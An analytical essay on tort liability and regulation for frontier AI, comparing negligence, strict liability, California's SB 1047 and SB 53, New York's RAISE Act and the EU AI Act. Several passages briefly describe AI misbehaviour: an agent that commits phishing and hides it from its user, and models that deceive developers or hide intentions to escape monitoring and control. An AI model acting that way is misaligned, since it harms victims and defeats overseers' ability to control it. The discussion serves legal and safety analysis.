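Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the basis of tort law for frontier AI because it covers every way a model can hurt someone, including through theft and internal use, which product law does not cover. But he would change it in two ways.

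One option is to ease the burden of proving carelessness. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to kill himself. The family can probably find evidence of carelessness in the company's records, but the search costs money and makes a settlement less valuable. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, as courts already do for accidents that rarely happen without carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Either would help families who can't find an expert witness, since many people who understand these models have worked for the companies and may still own shares in them.

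The other change would cover more kinds of injury. Negligence law rarely compensates people who have lost only money or suffered only distress. If a badly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, she may have no negligence claim, although she could sue a human salesman who did the same thing. Ramakrishnan would give developers a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

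Both changes help people whom a model has injured, but not someone attacked by a user who merely confided in the model. The victim's family needs judges to extend the affirmative duties, and judges do this slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that the great majority of viable claims settle first, as *Garcia* did. Fathom, an organisation that favours expert-written safety standards, adds that a juror may have to decide whether a company acted reasonably ten years earlier, when the field was new and chaotic.

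Ramakrishnan describes the federal AI LEAD Act as a right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles. Under the Act, a person injured by a chatbot's advice could sue without first persuading a state court that software is a product. But the bill addresses harm from the AI system itself, so it would not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police about a user.

Some state bills would reduce developers' liability. California's SB 813 would shield developers that comply with standards set by a third party, according to the law fellow Kevin Frazier in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Illinois SB 3444, proposed in 2026, would go further by protecting developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they had published their safety documents and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

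The case for a liability shield is that companies would know in advance what the law expects, and experts would set the standard instead of a jury. A shield is reasonable if the standard is demanding and the company has to meet it. The Illinois bill would instead shield a developer that carelessly released a model, as long as it had published the required documents, which is much easier than meeting a demanding standard. The developer would owe nothing to the victims of a disaster, so the bill would weaken the ordinary duty not to injure people as well as any duty to protect them.

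### From preventing harm to publishing a plan

California's SB 1047 was the clearest American attempt to impose a duty to prevent harm. It would have covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, according to a California Assembly analysis. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to put suitable safeguards in place, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

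SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", which negligence law already requires, but the bill went further in two ways. It covered harm that a model "materially enabled", so a developer could not have argued that the criminal who misused its model was the only one responsible. It also would have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety, whereas a negligence claim needs an injured person. The duty still concerned only the developer's own models, so it would have required nothing in the bystander case.

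Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and describes SB 1047 as stricter.

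California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased weights and uses outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for any of them. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but it could truthfully say that it uses very few.

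The legislature states in SB 53's opening findings that public safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". The findings impose no duty. The operative sections require developers to produce documents and reports and to be honest about them.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before passing it. An earlier version, in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly analysis lists other reductions, including a lower maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. For the smallest company in the highest tier, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

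New York followed the same path. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before release to prevent critical harms, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 almost word for word. It also cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

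The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter than California's law. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A large developer cannot operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and the companies together pay for the office that supervises them. The act's duties add to those under other laws, so a victim who cannot sue under the act keeps her negligence claim. She could try to use a violation as evidence of carelessness, but the company can still argue that somebody else was responsible.

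These laws let the state enforce a promise that victims could rarely enforce themselves. A developer that says it will test whether every model can help with biological weapons, and skips the test, can be fined even if nobody was hurt. But the developer writes the promise and can weaken it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act leaves less to the company's discretion. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply, and its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused,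 but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A duty to "mitigate" is weaker than a duty to "prevent", since a company can reduce a risk and still leave much of it. It is much stronger than a duty to "publish", because the Commission can find a company's safeguards inadequate even if the company followed its own plan exactly.

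The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a federal proposal, uses the broadest verbs. According to a description Ramakrishnan quotes, developers would have to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duty. This would cover the ordinary injuries that the California and New York laws leave out, but it would not protect a stranger whom a user attacks, because the duty is to users.

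In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's report that month, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would let the government stop a disaster at the last moment, if it knew about the danger by then. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that the override wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. If the override reached state negligence law, it would remove the duty that covers most of the five cases.

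### What a developer must report

The incident rules in California and New York are knowledge-triggered duties. In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

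The weakness of these laws is that they count theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that learns criminals have copied its most dangerous model has nothing to report under these laws until the criminals hurt someone, when a warning is much less useful to hospitals and network defenders. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators deliberately limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

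Under the European code, by contrast, a company that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of the weights, must report it within five days, even if nobody has been injured.

The American definition of an incident also leaves out most dangers discovered after a model's release. If a new test shows that a released model can design computer worms, that discovery doesn't count as an incident. The only kind of incident that doesn't require an injury is one in which a model deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

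The effect of a knowledge-triggered duty depends on what triggers it. A legislature that wanted the duty to protect people would start it when the developer learns of a theft or of a model's dangerous ability. Any duty of this kind might lead a developer to look less hard for dangers, which is a reason to combine it with a duty to test.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tort law should have a subsidiary role in governing frontier AI, and that they would probably prefer regulation if forced to choose. The law professor Gabriel Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). A regulator has to decide how dangerous a technology is before writing a rule, and experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) explains that liability doesn't require such agreement, because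 developers pay little if their models turn out to be safe and a lot if they turn out to be dangerous.

Weil wants strict liability because he thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. When the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they used well-established safety techniques without asking whether anyone should have built such a model when people know so little about controlling it.

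Rhode Island's S0358, which Weil helped to design, is a narrow version of his idea. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and hides this from the user. At present, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be a wrong if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking, so the bill lets a court presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the court would infer in a person who behaved that way. The developer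 could try to rebut this.

Courts could also impose strict liability without a new statute by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under the Third Restatement's test, the activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because so few people have the computing power, but he accepts that the second requirement is likely to be contested. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are quite hesitant to classify more activities as abnormally dangerous.

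Frazier objects that judges lack the technical knowledge to set rules for a field whose norms are still forming, and that a different rule in each state would favour large companies with many lawyers. Weil replies that strict liability avoids both problems, because judges don't have to decide what good practice is and companies have no local procedures to follow. A company only has to make its models safe enough to justify the cost of paying for accidents. This is a good answer for states that adopt the same rule, but a weaker one if Rhode Island has strict liability while Illinois has a liability shield.

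Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that it would make developers pay when others misuse their models. A developer would have to pay if a student used skills learned from an excellent AI programming tutor to steal cryptocurrency, or if a university badly retrained a sound model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient got the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would accept this, and he thinks a developer facing such a rule would offer fewer useful models. The developer would also struggle to insure against misuse, because a general-purpose model can be misused in many more ways than a narrow model for steering cars can go wrong.

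The Rhode Island bill avoids these examples because it excuses the developer whenever the user intended the harm or the company that modified the model could reasonably have foreseen it. But this leaves misuse to the law of negligence. A state that adopted the bill would still need the ordinary duty of care to cover cases where criminals use a model to write a computer worm, which is one of the dangers that worry people most.

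The two professors also disagree about whether negligence can apply to the decision to release a model. Weil thinks a negligence claim fails when a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented, because no court can then name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that the precaution may be not releasing the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan searched for cases in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Each company had instead said that it took reasonable precautions. He thinks a jury would probably punish a company that admitted releasing something it could not control.

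Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but Weil may still be right about most trials. Courts treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, so a jury will find it hard to call a release unreasonable if every competitor released a similar model that month. When developers are racing each other, the industry's practice may be careless.

Weil also objects that victims would struggle to prove their case. A victim who shows that the developer skipped a test must also show that the test would have prevented her injury, and nobody can trace a harmful answer through the inner workings of a model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed this requirement before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. Presuming in the same way that a skipped test would have prevented the injury would solve much of the problem without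 strict liability.

### Why the line between acts and omissions matters less

Strict liability removes most of the argument about acts and omissions because the plaintiff no longer has to show that the defendant did anything wrong. The *Gilead* plaintiffs lost because the company owed them no duty over when to sell its newer drug. If drugmakers had to pay for every injury their drugs caused, the plaintiffs would have sued over the injuries themselves, and nobody would have had to decide whether the delay in selling the newer drug was careless or counted as an act. Likewise, a person injured by a chatbot would have to show only that the product injured her, without arguing that a missing filter was part of releasing it.

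Strict liability still depends on the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it, because a court must decide whether the developer's model caused the harm or was merely present. If a user told a chatbot about a planned attack and it gave him no help or encouragement, the attack would have happened without it. The victim could not recover from the developer under strict liability, however much the company knew. Strict liability is the most demanding rule for harm caused by a developer's own model, but it creates no duty to act on dangers from elsewhere.

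This is also why strict liability and affirmative duties differ in kind. A legislature that wanted developers to report threats or software flaws would have to require that separately.

### Damages that a company cannot pay

Any rule that works by making companies pay for harm becomes less effective once the damage exceeds what the company is worth. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives a developer worth less than $1 trillion no reason to choose a release that might cause $1 trillion of damage over a more profitable one that is just as likely to cause $5 trillion.

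He gives a more detailed example with a company that has $5 billion and faces a possible disaster costing $200 billion. The first three columns below use his figures. The last two add the cost of each set of safeguards to the average loss. The fourth column counts only the $5 billion the company can lose under strict liability, and the fifth counts the full harm.

| Safeguards | Cost | Risk that remains | Company's average total cost | Average total cost to everyone |
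|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The public is best off with the comprehensive safeguards, but a company that cares only about money will choose the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability because a careful company can escape liability altogether. In the example, if a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the company can spend $50 million on them and owe nothing after a disaster. The basic safeguards would cost it $60 million on average, so it takes more care than it would under strict liability. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can argue for good practice by telling its leaders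 that it will protect them in court.

But the advantage is limited, even on his own figures. If the court demanded the comprehensive safeguards, which the public needs, the company would still choose the basic ones, because an average cost of $60 million is less than a certain cost of $200 million. The comprehensive safeguards would be its cheapest choice only if it had at least $30 billion to lose. Negligence therefore also becomes a weaker deterrent, though later.

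Court-made affirmative duties and knowledge-triggered duties have the same problem where they are enforced through damages. Investors now value the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the limit is higher for them than for the company in the example. But much of that value would vanish after a disaster that led to such claims, and smaller developers can also train or adapt dangerous models.

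The first of Weil's two remedies is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for models with more dangerous abilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the Berkman Klein Center's summary of a talk he gave. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster will want to inspect the safeguards and charge more if they are poor. This works only for risks that insurers will take on, and none will cover losses of several trillion dollars.

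In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes punitive damages when a model causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe. The court would make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as the damage it caused. Weil suggests putting part of the money into an AI safety fund.

Weil's proposal would require very large awards. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is $100 million on average, and the same weakness has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a small accident. To charge the developer $100 million on average, the court would have to add $10 billion to the damages in every small accident. If the small accident did $20 million of harm, the added amount would be 500 times the ordinary damages. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more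 than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, so courts would have to depart a long way from that guidance to adopt the proposal.

Weil accepts that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones, and that it is unlikely to be enough against a danger that produces no near misses. A model that hides its intentions until it can escape human control might be such a danger.

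These limits explain why Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should build on torts instead. He has since changed his mind because highly dangerous AI abilities are now emerging. In his article, he proposes that legislatures consider making officers and directors pay personally when a safeguard already used by a comparable developer might have prevented a catastrophe. But he doubts that any change to liability rules will be enough without independent checks before anyone is hurt.

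Regulation before harm occurs can work even if the company could not pay for the damage afterwards, but its effect depends on the penalty and the regulator. A company will not spend $200 million on safeguards to avoid a $1 million fine, but it might do so to avoid an order that stops a release. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies can gain undue influence over a regulator and that rules fall behind a fast-moving technology, so they would keep tort law even under a good regulatory regime.

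### The five cases under the five regimes

The next table shows what each regime would require in each test case. The flagged-user row assumes that the user only confided in the model. The bystander row assumes that the developer has neither disclosed the flaw nor released the model.

| Case | Negligence alone | Negligence plus court-made duties | Knowledge-triggered duties | Duty to prevent severe harm | Strict liability |
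|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice | Pays if careless | Same | Must fix an error it knows about | Usually too small to count | Pays even if careful |
| Flagged user | Owes nothing | Might have to act | Must act if the threat meets the threshold | Usually too small to count | Owes nothing |
| Stolen model | Pays if it guarded the weights carelessly | Same, and must respond to the theft | Must warn once it knows of the theft | Must secure the weights in advance | Depends on whether the law covers misuse |
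| Late discovery | Must take care with models it still runs | Also with copies it no longer controls | Must warn or fix | Must keep assessing and reducing the risk | Pays, even for injuries before the discovery |
| Bystander | Owes nothing | Owes nothing without a promise or relationship | Must tell the software's maker | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |

In the faulty-advice case, the user already has a negligence claim, and the court-made duties add nothing because the model itself gave the bad advice. A knowledge-triggered duty would help her only if the developer already knew that the model confused the two medicines. SB 1047 and its successors deal with catastrophes, so they would not apply to one person in hospital, but the duty to users in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would cover her. Under general strict liability, she would not have to prove carelessness. The Rhode Island bill would not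 help her because it excludes people injured while using the model. Weil concentrates on outsiders on the grounds that an unhappy user can move to a competitor, but moving does little for a user who has already taken the pills.

The regimes differ most on the flagged-user case. Under negligence alone, the company owes the victim nothing because it did not create the danger. Judges could extend the therapist's duty to the company, or a legislature could set a threshold for reporting threats. The statutes on catastrophic risk don't cover the case. California's and New York's apply only to an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model must have played a listed part, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge attack hurt fewer people than that. Under strict liability, the company pays nothing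 because the model did not cause the attack.

In the stolen-model case, ordinary negligence covers careless storage, and the court-made duties add only a duty to respond after the theft. A well-drafted knowledge-triggered duty would also require a response, but by a deadline. The California and New York versions apply only after an injury. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity from the start, while the two state laws require a developer to publish its security practices for unreleased weights and follow them. But the state laws' definition of "catastrophic risk" covers cyberattacks only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover attacks in which thieves direct the stolen model step by step.

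Whether strict liability covers harm done with a stolen model depends on how the law is written. The Rhode Island bill would excuse the developer because the thieves intended the harm. But the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation, recommended strict liability for malicious use of stolen systems and of openly published weights, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under that rule, even a developer with excellent security would have to pay for harm a foreign intelligence service did with its stolen model. Supporters could answer that the developer chose to build a model that others would want to steal.

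In the late-discovery case, negligence alone covers a model that the developer still runs, but for copies that other people have downloaded, a plaintiff needs the court-made duty about continuing risks. A knowledge-triggered duty would cover both and could set a deadline for warning people. Article 55 goes further because it requires the developer to keep assessing risks that arise from a model's use, so a company could not avoid the duty by never running another test. Under strict liability, the date of discovery doesn't matter, except under the defence in Europe's product liability directive.

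Only a knowledge-triggered duty would change the result in the bystander case, and only if it covered dangers in other people's products. None of the laws and bills described here covers those dangers. Those that make developers assess or prevent risks address the risks of their own models, and the flaw in another company's software becomes such a risk only when the developer releases a model that can find it.
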